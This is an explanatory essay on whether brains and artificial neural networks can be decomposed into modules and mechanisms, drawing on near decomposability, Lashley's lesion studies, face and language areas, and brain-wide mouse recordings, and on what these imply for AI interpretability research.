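# Whether neuroscience shows that neural systems resist decomposition into modules and mechanisms

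## What does it mean to say that a neural system resists decomposition?

A neural system, whether a brain or an artificial neural network, consists of many simple elements that act on one another. One way to explain such a system is to divide it into parts, find out what each part does, and work out how the parts together produce the behaviour of the whole. Neuroscientists have tried this on brains since the nineteenth century, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability are now trying it on trained artificial networks. Their critics argue that the older effort has largely failed and that the newer one will fail for the same reasons.

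### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, gives the general form of the argument. They describe a complex system as one with huge numbers of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. A connection is nonlinear when its effect is not proportional to its cause, so doubling the input may change nothing or a great deal. Such a system has emergent properties, which appear only when enough components act together. Scientists begin studying such systems at a high level. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large AI models are complex in the same sense, and that researchers should also study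 them from the top down, starting from patterns of activity across many units rather than from single units and their connections. They also cite experiments in which models often kept most of their behaviour after researchers removed entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than the components in isolation.

That commentary uses neuroscience mostly as an analogy. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, predicts that interpretability researchers, who have adopted neuroscientists' tools, will also find that complex systems "do not easily yield" to them. In the localization illusion, for example, an experimenter alters some units, sees a specific change in behaviour, and wrongly concludes that those units are responsible for the function. This criticism concerns the tools and leaves open whether a brain has separable parts,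 whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott locate the difficulty in the systems themselves.

Defenders of interpretability accept much of the history. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook urge AI researchers to adopt the discovery methods of the life sciences, but grant that many neuroscientists see no comprehensive mechanistic account of the brain after decades of work. Defenders and critics disagree about why there is no such account, and about how much the reason is specific to brains.

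### Brains, artificial networks and the tools for studying them

A neuron is a cell that sends short electrical pulses. At synapses, the junctions between neurons, activity in one cell makes the next more or less likely to send pulses of its own. An artificial network loosely imitates this with units that each hold a number. To compute a unit's value, the computer multiplies the values of other units by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum. The weights act roughly like synapses. Training gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs are good, and no programmer assigns functions to the units. Researchers must therefore discover any division of labour in a trained network, much as they must in an animal.

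Recording means measuring the activity of neurons or units while the system works. Researchers may be able to use a recording to predict something else, such as whether a rat is about to turn left or right, which is called decoding. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries the information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. Silencing is an intervention in which researchers switch off chosen neurons, for example with a drug or light, and look for a change in behaviour. In artificial networks, this is called ablation. A change in behaviour does not show that the silenced part does the job, because a part may be necessary for a job without doing it, just as a car needs its fuel line to run even though the fuel line does not turn the wheels.

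Injury and disease also silence parts of the brain, though less precisely. Neurologists look for double dissociations, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part impairs B and spares A. For example, some patients cannot recognise faces and others cannot see motion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) notes that both deficits occur in people whose cognition is otherwise normal. One deficit alone would prove little, because the impaired function may simply be more fragile than the spared one. Finding the opposite case as well rules out that explanation. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, warns against reading too much into double dissociations, because modellers have produced them by damaging a single artificial network. But he adds that different regions of such a network had taken on different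 tasks. If so, a double dissociation is still evidence of specialised parts, though not of wholly separate ones.

### Decomposition, localization, mechanism, module

Much of this dispute's vocabulary comes from Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering complexity* (1993). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the book is the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a movement in the philosophy of science that treats explanation in biology as a search for mechanisms rather than general laws.

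To decompose a system is to divide it into parts and say what each part does and how the parts interact. To localize a function is to assign it to a particular physical part. A researcher can make some progress by identifying only the functions or only the physical parts. A psychologist may split reading into operations such as recognising letters and retrieving words without knowing where in the brain they happen, and an anatomist may divide the cortex into areas without knowing what they do. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, describes localization as the hypothesis that links an operation on the psychologist's list to a part on the anatomist's.

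The simplest hypothesis assigns a whole capacity to one place, as the physician Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Ylikoski points out that even a correct hypothesis of this kind identifies what produces the effect but not how, so researchers still have to explain how the area produces it. Explanation begins when they break the capacity into smaller operations and find the parts that perform them. Those parts may be scattered across the brain, may serve several capacities, and may feed back on one another.

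A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Bechtel's example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. As the flywheel speeds up, two hinged arms on a spindle swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had argued that the governor does not divide into separate agents with separate tasks, because everything in it influences everything else continuously. Bechtel replies that the valve, the arms and the flywheel plainly do different things, and that anyone explaining the governor has to say what each does. An engineer might have listed in advance the tasks of measuring the speed, comparing it with the target and calculating a correction, and the governor does not divide in that way. Failing to find the tasks one expected is therefore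 weak evidence that a system's parts have no distinct tasks.

The word "module" is more ambiguous, since it has a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) gave modules nine characteristic features, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and a fixed neural architecture. The central feature is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information from the rest of the mind while it works. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing in and one with arrowheads pointing out, still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them. Fodor allowed that modularity comes in degrees, and held that perception and language have a good deal of it while reasoning and belief formation have little.

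In the looser sense, a module is a part that does a distinct job and can be changed or removed with little effect on other jobs. It need not be encapsulated. Bechtel requires even less of the components in a mechanism. They need only enough independence for a researcher to say what each one does, and they may modulate one another all the time. He cites a 1991 map of the macaque's visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of all those possible. Investigators still attribute colour, shape and movement to different regions of that system. So common findings, such as that knowledge from elsewhere affects perception or that one area takes part in several tasks, can rule out modules in Fodor's sense without ruling out decomposition.

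### Near decomposability

Bechtel and Richardson built on the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's account of how independent a system's parts need to be. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside them. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, and the whole building becomes uniform after a few days. Each subsystem therefore behaves nearly independently in the short run and depends on the others only through an aggregate in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough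 to track the building's temperature.

A small network can illustrate the condition precisely. Four units form two pairs, A and B. Each unit's next value is the weighted sum of all four current values, including its own. Both units in A start at 1, and both in B start at 0. Suppose every weight within a pair is 0.45 and every weight between pairs is 0.01. After one step, each unit in A has the value 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, and each unit in B has 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Ignoring the connections between pairs gives 0.9 and 0, which is nearly right. If the weights are instead 0.25 within pairs and 0.20 between them, one step gives 0.5 for each unit in A and 0.4 for each unit in B. Ignoring the connections between pairs still gives 0 for B, and at the next step it gives the wrong value for A as well.

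| Weights within / between pairs | Step | A, B in the whole network | A, B treated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 / 0.01 | 1 | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.90, 0 |
| 0.45 / 0.01 | 2 | 0.81, 0.04 | 0.81, 0 |
| 0.25 / 0.20 | 1 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0 |
| 0.25 / 0.20 | 2 | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.25, 0 |

The argument from complexity looks incomplete in light of this example. A nearly decomposable system also has weak connections everywhere, so their presence alone doesn't rule out decomposition. Decomposition becomes difficult when no connections are clearly stronger than the rest, or when there are so many weak ones that their effects add up to something large. If fifty other pairs, all at 1, fed into B through weights of 0.01, B would receive 1.0 from outside, more than the 0.9 it could supply to itself at full activity. This could happen in a brain or a large AI model, but it depends on the pattern and strength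 of the connections and on whether their effects add up or cancel, which we can only find out by measuring. Nonlinearity makes the measurement harder because the effect of one part on another may depend on the state of both.

In the second network, the pairs depend heavily on each other, but the sum of the A and B values and the difference between them evolve independently. At each step the sum shrinks to 0.9 of its previous value and the difference to 0.1, and neither affects the other. The network therefore decomposes into patterns of activity, though not into groups of units, so a claim that a system does not decompose is incomplete unless one specifies the kind of parts. A linear network as symmetrical as this one can always be decomposed into such patterns, but a nonlinear network may not be, and a pattern that evolves independently need not perform a recognizable function.

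Working from the top down still involves looking for parts. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into fronts and pressure systems. The patterns of activity that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying are likewise candidates for parts, at a coarser grain than neurons. According to Ylikoski, researchers can search for mechanisms from the top down or from the bottom up, but either way they assume that the system is nearly decomposable. Explaining how a model works, from either direction, requires this assumption, though steering its behaviour may not.

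Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but he thought evolution would make them common in nature. He illustrated this with two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts. One assembles stable units of ten parts, then joins those into larger units. The other builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimated, the second watchmaker would take about four thousand times as long per watch. By the same reasoning, evolution should reach complex forms much faster through stable subassemblies. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on modularity reports objections to a related argument for modules in the mind. It says that evolution cannot alter every trait separately (the number of lungs is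 tied to the body's two-sided symmetry), and that the way brains develop seems to prevent selection from enlarging one area independently of the others. Simon himself noted that complex systems without a nearly decomposable structure might largely escape human observation and understanding, in which case nature would look more decomposable than it is.

### Three readings of "resist"

If brains had no separable parts, we would expect a long record of failure to decompose them. We would expect the same if the parts existed but the available methods could not identify them, or if researchers could find the parts but the full account was too large for anyone to understand. These possibilities have different consequences for AI. For example, the limits of electrodes and microscopes need not be a problem for someone who can read every value in an artificial network.

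The boldest claim is that no separable parts exist. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failure to the dependence of parts on their context and to constraints that act on the system as a whole, and argues that it is not an artifact of network approaches. Evidence for the claim would have to resemble the second toy network, but without a sum and difference that can be treated separately. Interactions would have to be as strong between the parts of every proposed division as within them, including divisions into patterns of activity, and remain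 so when the recordings cover the entire system. Silencing any units would have to degrade all functions together. A single division that allowed good predictions about each part from that part's own state would be strong evidence against the claim. Ylikoski considers the extreme version, a brain in which any region can do any job, already refuted. The versions worth testing concern particular functions, and Fodor's is the best known. He thought that a successful science requires that "nature should have joints to carve it at", and he doubted that thought has such joints, because almost anything a person knows may bear on what that person comes to believe.

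A more hopeful view is that the parts exist and present methods miss them. Bechtel's *Decomposing the brain* (2002) defends this view against the psychologist William Uttal, who expected that mental operations would not break down into elementary operations in distinct brain regions. Bechtel expects the first decompositions to be crude and mostly wrong, and progress to come from revising them. Ylikoski says a failed localization can be more informative than a successful one, if the hypothesis was simple enough for researchers to see where it went wrong. The weakness of this view is that its defenders can always blame the methods. Ylikoski concedes that the assumption that the parts exist comes into doubt if attempts fail "again and again", but doesn't say how many failures are enough. Two kinds of test give better evidence. Researchers can try their methods on a system whose parts they already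 know. If the methods fail there, their failure on a brain is weak evidence that the brain lacks parts. Researchers can also apply a newer technique to a system where an older one failed, and test any parts it finds by silencing or altering them.

The remaining possibility is that researchers can find the parts but the full account is too large to grasp. Bechtel and Richardson, whom Ylikoski quotes, observe that people cannot use information about large numbers of components or complex interactions among them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any short explanation of such a model could be faithful to it. But even a large system can have a short description if its structure repeats. Simon gives the example of a grid of 64 letters that needs only 35 symbols once the recurring blocks are named. Kästner and Crook argue similarly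 that the patterns that matter in AI may involve many weights and recur many times, and that for many purposes an account need not describe single weights. A system would resist decomposition in this sense if the description of each part survived testing and the combined description predicted the behaviour of the whole, but further study kept lengthening that description until only a computer could use it.

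## Are mental functions located in particular parts of the brain?

Around 1800 the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, among them memory for words and love of one's offspring, and assigned each to its own organ on the surface of the brain. He supposed that a strong faculty had a large organ and that the skull bulged over it, so an examiner could read a person's character from the bumps on the head. His followers called this doctrine phrenology. It was wrong about skulls and nearly everything on its map, but two of Gall's assumptions outlived it: that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has parts with different jobs, and that ordinary words for human abilities name those jobs. Neuroscientists have kept finding evidence that parts of the cortex do different jobs, but they have had much more trouble saying what those jobs are.

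The French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested Gall's claim by removing parts of the brains of living animals, many of them pigeons. As he removed more of the cerebral hemispheres, perception, memory and will seemed to fade together. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a history of early theories of memory, quotes him as writing in 1824, "Unity is the great reigning principle". In the same passage, he acknowledged that the parts of the nervous system have "proper functions", and he held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, coordinates movement. He denied specialisation only within the hemispheres. His evidence for that was thin, since he watched the animals' general behaviour and could easily have missed a narrow deficit.

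Paul Broca based his claim about speech on two patients. One, a man named Leborgne, could say almost nothing but the syllable "tan", though he seemed to understand what people told him. When he died in 1861, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe, and a few months later he found similar damage in a second man who had lost all but a few words. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke linked a different problem, fluent speech with poor comprehension, to damage further back, in the temporal lobe. These cases come close to a double dissociation, but they did not settle how large the speech area is. Researchers who scanned both of Broca's patients' preserved brains in 2007 found that the damage ran deep below the surface, into fibres that connect distant regions. The area is also not always necessary for language. *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter,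 notes that young children who lose both Broca's and Wernicke's areas regularly go on to acquire normal language.

### Lashley's rats

By the 1880s most physiologists had accepted localization. The most famous evidence against it came from the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who wanted to know where in the cortex a rat keeps the memory of a maze. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes the procedure from Lashley's 1929 book. Rats ran the maze five times a day until they had made ten runs in a row without an error, then rested for ten days and relearned it to the same standard. Lashley then removed part of the cortex and, ten days later, retrained them for up to 150 runs. If the memory lay in one spot, the rats that lost that spot should have forgotten the maze and the others should have remembered it. Lashley reported that forgetting depended on how much cortex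 he had removed, and hardly at all on where.

Other rats lost cortex before they had learned anything, and their errors also rose with the size of the injury. The correlation between the two (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect match in rank) was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for one with three and 0.30 for one with a single blind alley. Lashley concluded that performance of a complex function declines in proportion to the amount of cortex lost (mass action), and that any intact part of an area can carry out the functions that the lost parts had performed (equipotentiality).

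The samples of 1929 were small. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, therefore trained 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones. Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors, and the experimenters reconstructed each injury without looking at that rat's record. The intact rats and all but two of the operated ones then trained on a common maze with eight blind alleys. Training there stopped after 100 runs at most, and 47 of the operated rats had still not managed ten errorless runs in a row. The averages were:

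| Cortex removed | Average errors in training |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |

Lashley and Wiley fitted the results from this maze with the curve E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L), where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex removed. On this curve, errors double with roughly every ten additional percentage points of cortex removed, though Lashley and Wiley warned against reading much into its exact form. They found no threshold below which an injury did no harm, and the results of this much larger experiment remained consistent with mass action.

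The evidence for equipotentiality was weaker. Lashley and Wiley compared rats that had lost about 16 per cent of the cortex, nearly all of it from one area. Rats with injuries to the motor, touch or visual area averaged between 150 and 175 errors, while those with injuries to the auditory area averaged 92. Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether the areas were exactly equivalent. In every group, the spread between individual rats was larger than the group's average, so the study could have missed even sizeable differences between areas.

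Lashley never believed that the whole cortex was uniform, and in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) he called specialization "an indisputable fact". His example was that rats trained to choose the brighter of two alleys lost the habit only after damage to the visual area. A brain without separable parts would not show this pattern. Lashley did find one task that suffered from injury anywhere in the cortex.

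The usual explanation is that a maze is a poor test of localization. A running rat can use touch, smell, hearing and sight, and according to W. W. Norton's chapter, each association between a cue and a turn could have its own small place in the cortex. Suppose a rat relies on ten equally useful cues, and a different tenth of the cortex handles each. Removing any two tenths would deprive the rat of two cues, so the loss would depend on the size of the injury and not on its position, even though every part of the cortex has exactly one job. A uniform cortex would produce the same pattern, so mass action on such a task can't show whether the cortex is uniform or divided.

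Lashley had evidence that the loss of a sense can't fully explain why brain damage disrupted maze running. Blinding trained rats did not disturb the maze habit, but destroying the visual area abolished it, even in rats that had been blind throughout training. This doesn't establish equipotentiality, because the visual area may do something for navigation that requires no input from the eyes. Finding out would require splitting "running a maze" into smaller operations, which Lashley knew he had not done. *The Influence of "Background Theories"* quotes private notes in which he called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing" and said that psychologists were scarcely nearer to analysing it than to analysing the learning of calculus.

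Later work found that the location of an injury does matter. When Thomas reanalysed the 1929 data on remembering, he found that five rats with injuries of about 10 per cent, all towards the back of the cortex in the parietal and occipital regions, made significantly more errors after surgery than before. Among rats that had lost 12 to 15 per cent, those with damage in these regions got worse, while those with little or none there did not. The groups had only four or five rats each. Five other rats with smaller injuries in the same place showed no loss, so the size of the injury mattered too. Firmer evidence came from new surgery in *Posterior association cortex lesions in rats* (Boyd and Thomas, 1977), which found that parietal damage impaired maze running and temporal damage impaired reversal learning, in which a rat must switch to the choice that previously earned no reward.

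In 1950 Lashley reviewed his 33 years of searching for the memory trace and joked that the evidence seemed to imply that learning "just is not possible". His conclusion was narrower than is often assumed. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he held that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex. That is compatible with different areas having different functions.

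### Areas for faces

The modern case for localization starts from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A scanner records these changes in voxels, cubes a few millimetres wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. In 1997 the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues compared people's brain activity when they looked at faces and when they looked at assorted objects. A patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, now known as the fusiform face area, responded much more to faces. *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* recounts that Kanwisher's group concluded only that the area might be specifically involved in perceiving faces, and did not rule out a role for other structures. About half the volunteers showed the patch only on the right side of the brain.

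A strong response to faces does not show that the brain needs the area to see them, and experimenters can rarely intervene in human brains to find out. Monkeys have several such areas, called face patches. Electrode recordings in one patch showed that nearly all the neurons responded far more to faces than to other objects. Afraz and colleagues (2006) trained monkeys to report whether a noisy picture showed a face, then passed a small current through clusters of face-selective neurons. The monkeys reported faces more often, while current at other sites had no effect of this kind. Sadagopan and colleagues (2017) silenced a face patch with a drug. The monkeys became worse at finding faces in cluttered scenes, but not at finding bodies or objects. Silencing tissue outside the patch did not impair them.

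In 1997, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man known as C.K., who could barely recognise objects after a head injury but still recognised faces normally. His case and those of the patients who cannot recognise faces form a double dissociation. Anyone who holds that the visual system has no separable parts has to explain these cases together with the monkey experiments, and I know of no explanation that doesn't involve specialised tissue.

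In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the history of neuroscience with that of AI interpretability. They argue that interventions of this kind establish that face-selective neurons contribute to face perception, but not what those neurons compute or how other regions use the result.

### The language network

Language is the best case for localizing a distinctively human ability. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev describe a network of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left, that is active when people understand or produce language, whether spoken or written. The same areas respond weakly or not at all to arithmetic, music and many kinds of reasoning. Some people with very severe language loss can still do arithmetic, which fits this pattern.

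The evidence depends on finding the language network in each person separately. A volunteer reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the researchers pick out the voxels that respond more to the sentences. They then use separate scans to measure how those voxels respond to other tasks. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* explains that the older practice of averaging brains together works badly because functional areas sit in slightly different places in different people, and language areas lie close to areas that do other things.

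Averaging brain activity across people can make specialised areas look general. For example, a centimetre-wide strip of cortex might respond to language, and the strip next to it, equally wide, to effortful tasks of any kind. If their positions shift by a centimetre from person to person, both strips will appear to respond to both language and effort in the average brain. More volunteers will not help, as *The Domain-General Multiple Demand Network Is More Active in Early Balanced Bilinguals* points out, because they add more misaligned brains. Something like this seems to have happened with Broca's area. Group studies found it active in a puzzling variety of tasks, while studies of individuals found a language area inside it, next to an area that responds to difficulty in general.

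Other research groups find much the same network with a different method. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* identified it from regions whose activity rises and falls together, and only then tested what it responds to. Meaningful sentences activated it more than nonword ones, while adjacent networks showed little activity or a decrease. The regions were not chosen for their response to sentences, so the result cannot be an artifact of that choice. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, add that the network still responds to sentences when the task changes.

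*Consistency and variability in functional localisers* found surprisingly low agreement within the same person when researchers used this method to locate areas for words and objects, and recommended collecting more data from each volunteer. A boundary drawn from a short scan is an estimate and may differ from one scan to the next.

### Overlap, reuse and thresholds

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea that the brain recognises a face by activating a face area. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses and several kinds of small objects. For each category, the researchers recorded the pattern of strong and weak responses across the whole object-sensitive part of the temporal lobe, then split the data in half. Comparing the halves identified the category about 96 per cent of the time, because a category's pattern in one half usually resembled its pattern in the other more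 than it resembled another category's. The method still worked well after they discarded the voxels that responded most to the category being identified. So tissue outside the face area also carries information about faces, and the face area itself carries some information about other things.

Decoding alone can't show that the brain uses this information. Hu and colleagues cite a later experiment in which the category of a picture could be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. Haxby's finding refutes the view that only the face area has information about faces, but it is compatible with the results in monkeys, where silencing one patch harmed face detection but not the other abilities tested.

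The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson challenged localization on different grounds. His 2010 review pooled well over a thousand fMRI experiments and found that a typical region of cortex was active in about nine of eleven broad kinds of task. He argued that evolution and learning continually reuse old circuits for new purposes, so abilities differ mostly in which regions they combine. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further and treats networks as the proper units of function. On this view, a region belongs to different networks at different times, and its function depends on the network it belongs to at the time.

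Anderson's regions were large, and his data came mostly from group averages. Both make separate neighbouring areas look like a single shared region, as happened with the two strips, so his count overstates reuse by an unknown amount. But this blurring probably doesn't explain all the reuse he found, because some regions respond to almost any difficult task even when researchers locate them in each person individually.

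In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss, Pessoa and colleagues (2024) use these findings to argue that human neuroscience should stop searching by default for the area behind each ability or disorder. They cite reuse, the dependence of a region's activity on context, and the ability of different systems to support the same function. Their most original argument is that standard brain maps, when based on few volunteers, show only the strongest part of a response that may cover most of the brain. The standard analysis tests each voxel separately and colours in only those that pass a strict threshold. The threshold has to be strict because a brain image contains so many voxels that some would pass a looser one by chance.

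A small study can miss brain regions that respond to a task. Suppose 25 people perform a task that activates two regions. The average response is 0.8 times the standard deviation between people in region A and 0.3 times in region B. The test statistic is roughly this ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of people, which gives 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 for A and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for B. With a typical threshold of 3.1, and allowing for chance variation, A will pass in about 82 per cent of such experiments and B in about 5 per cent, so the published map will usually show only A. With 400 people, the statistic for B rises to 0.3 × 20 = 6, and both regions appear.

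In 2012, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues scanned three people a hundred times each on a simple visual task. When they averaged the results, they found activity timed to the task in more than 95 per cent of the brain. So we can't infer from a blank area on an ordinary brain map that the area plays no part in the task.

But activity throughout the brain during a task is weak evidence that the whole brain is doing the task. A task also changes a person's alertness, eye movements and breathing, all of which can affect activity far from the regions that do the task. The same problem applies to recordings from across the mouse brain. The argument from thresholds is also weaker against the language network than against ordinary brain maps, because the evidence for that network comes from comparing how strongly the same voxels respond to different tasks. A region may respond a little to arithmetic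 and still respond many times more strongly to sentences.

Noble and colleagues concede that brain tissue is not all interchangeable, and doubt that any serious neuroscientist believes it is. They expect specialised circuits for sensory and automatic processes, but less specialisation for abilities that evolved recently, because these have more old circuitry to reuse. Language does not fit that expectation well. It is among the newest human abilities, yet its network is among the most selective found outside the sensory and motor areas.

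### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about what size and shape a part can be. Anderson counted functions for large blocks of cortex, whereas Fedorenko's group counts them for small areas whose borders differ from person to person. Neither side now insists that a part must be a single spot. The language network consists of separate areas, so defenders of localization and defenders of networks can cite the same scan as support. Bechtel and Richardson's kind of decomposition allows for both localization and networks, as long as the areas do distinguishable things.

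The two sides also differ over whether a part must serve one function only. *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness* reports that researchers gave up strict modularity for faces because the areas involved also respond, in varying degrees, to other stimuli. That is a good reason to drop a module with a single exclusive use. A module in the looser sense only has to be removable without much harm to other jobs, and the silenced face patch came close to that. Moeller and colleagues (2017) found where the separation ends. Current in a monkey's face patches distorted its perception of faces and left many objects alone, but it also changed the appearance of some face-like things, such as apples. (Single neurons that respond to several things at once pose a similar problem on a smaller scale.)

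The fusiform face area may be misnamed. Researchers agree on where it is but have long disputed what operation it performs. Kanwisher's side holds that it handles faces in particular. Kanwisher's opponents think it distinguishes similar members of any category that a person knows well. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists their evidence that the area becomes more selective for cars, birds or chess positions in people with the relevant expertise. The opponents also trained volunteers to recognise greebles, invented objects that come in families, but that test is hard to interpret because greebles look somewhat like faces. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes both views as still under discussion.

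Some researchers have therefore tried to identify smaller operations instead of asking which area is "for faces". *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2012) presents evidence that the area represents a face as a whole and does not handle eyes, nose and mouth separately. In Haxby's own model, from 2000, the fusiform area processes the stable structure of a face, and another area, higher in the temporal lobe, processes the features that change, such as gaze and expression. This model is a full decomposition into parts, operations and connections, although advocates of networks often cite it against modules. Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded single neurons in monkeys. They described each face by 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, and found that a face cell's activity roughly follows a weighted sum of those numbers. From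 about 200 cells they could reconstruct the face that the monkey was looking at. "Measures a face along one direction in a space of possible faces" describes a cell's job much better than "sees faces", and no such operation appears on Gall's list.

Researchers using fMRI can easily tell the language network apart from its neighbours, but they have not yet divided it into parts that perform different operations. Fedorenko's group looked for a division of labour between grammar and word meaning within the network, and found that every area they tested responded to both. Such a division may still exist among neurons too closely intermixed for fMRI to separate.

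## If a signal appears all over the brain, is the computation spread out too?

Electrodes can pick out single neurons, which brain scanners can't, but until recently neuroscientists recorded from only a few regions at a time, mostly ones they already suspected were involved, and used many different tasks. In 2017 some of them founded the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice in many laboratories on one task and records from nearly the whole brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) found traces of a simple decision in many regions. Recordings alone can't show that the brain decides as a whole, although some press reports took this finding to mean that. Experiments in which researchers silence regions have given more uneven results across the brain.

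### A map of one decision

In the task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The patch ranges from full contrast to invisible. For the first 90 trials it is equally likely to appear on either side. After that it appears on one side in 80 per cent of trials for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then on the other side equally often in the next block, with no cue to mark the change. A mouse that keeps track of recent trials can therefore do better than chance even when it sees nothing. The mice chose correctly on 58.7 per cent of the invisible trials and on about 81 per cent of all trials.

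Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice and inserted Neuropixels probes, thin shanks with hundreds of recording sites, 699 times across 279 brain areas. Software sorted the electrical pulses into 621,733 units. Many of these mix pulses from several neurons, and only 75,708, about one in eight, passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron. The main analyses used 62,857 of those that passed, from the 201 regions with enough data.

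Two problems make it easy to find signals that are not there. First, the side of the patch and the direction of the turn usually agree, so a region that carries only the turn will seem to carry the patch as well. Meshulam and colleagues' decoder did not correct for this, but their tests on single neurons did, by comparing trials that differed in only one variable. Second, recordings and behaviour both drift slowly over a session, and two slow signals often correlate by accident. The team therefore checked how well the same activity predicted simulated sessions, or sessions from other mice, and counted only what exceeded that baseline.

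| Variable | When measured | How widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appears | 0.5% of neurons |
| Direction of the turn | Last 100 ms before the wheel moves | 4% of neurons |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Decodable from nearly all regions |
| Wheel speed | From just before to 1 s after the wheel starts moving | Decodable from 163 of 201 regions |

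Information about the patch was the most confined. It reached the visual thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, and two higher visual areas after 57 and 78. Parts of the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about a tenth of the neurons responded, perhaps because many of them respond only to parts of the screen where the patch never appeared.

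Signals about the coming turn of the wheel were strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, and weaker across much of the cortex. They could reflect either choosing a direction or preparing to move, but not the feel of the wheel, because the analysis stopped before the wheel moved. The "reward" signal is also ambiguous. Mice lick up the water they receive as a reward, and during rewards many regions showed a shared rhythm of about ten cycles per second that closely followed the licking. Much of the "reward" signal may therefore reflect movement rather than the mouse's success.

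Counting regions also makes a signal look more widespread than it is, because a region can count even when only a few of its neurons carry the variable. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) found that most areas of the mouse brain accumulated visual evidence, but only in sparse groups of neurons. How widely a signal appears also depends on the task. In an experiment with tones, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) decoded the sound selectively from the auditory cortex and the choice from a secondary motor area, as reported in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*.

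In the collaboration's companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) studied what the mice expected to see. They calculated the best estimate a mouse could have formed, from the trials so far, of where the next patch would appear. They then tried to decode that estimate from the half-second of brain activity that ended just before the patch appeared, when the mouse was holding the wheel still. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions (30 per cent), and in 58 regions (24 per cent) after adding imaging data and correcting for the number of regions tested. The true number is probably higher, because a region needed about ten recordings for a reliable result and the typical region had six.

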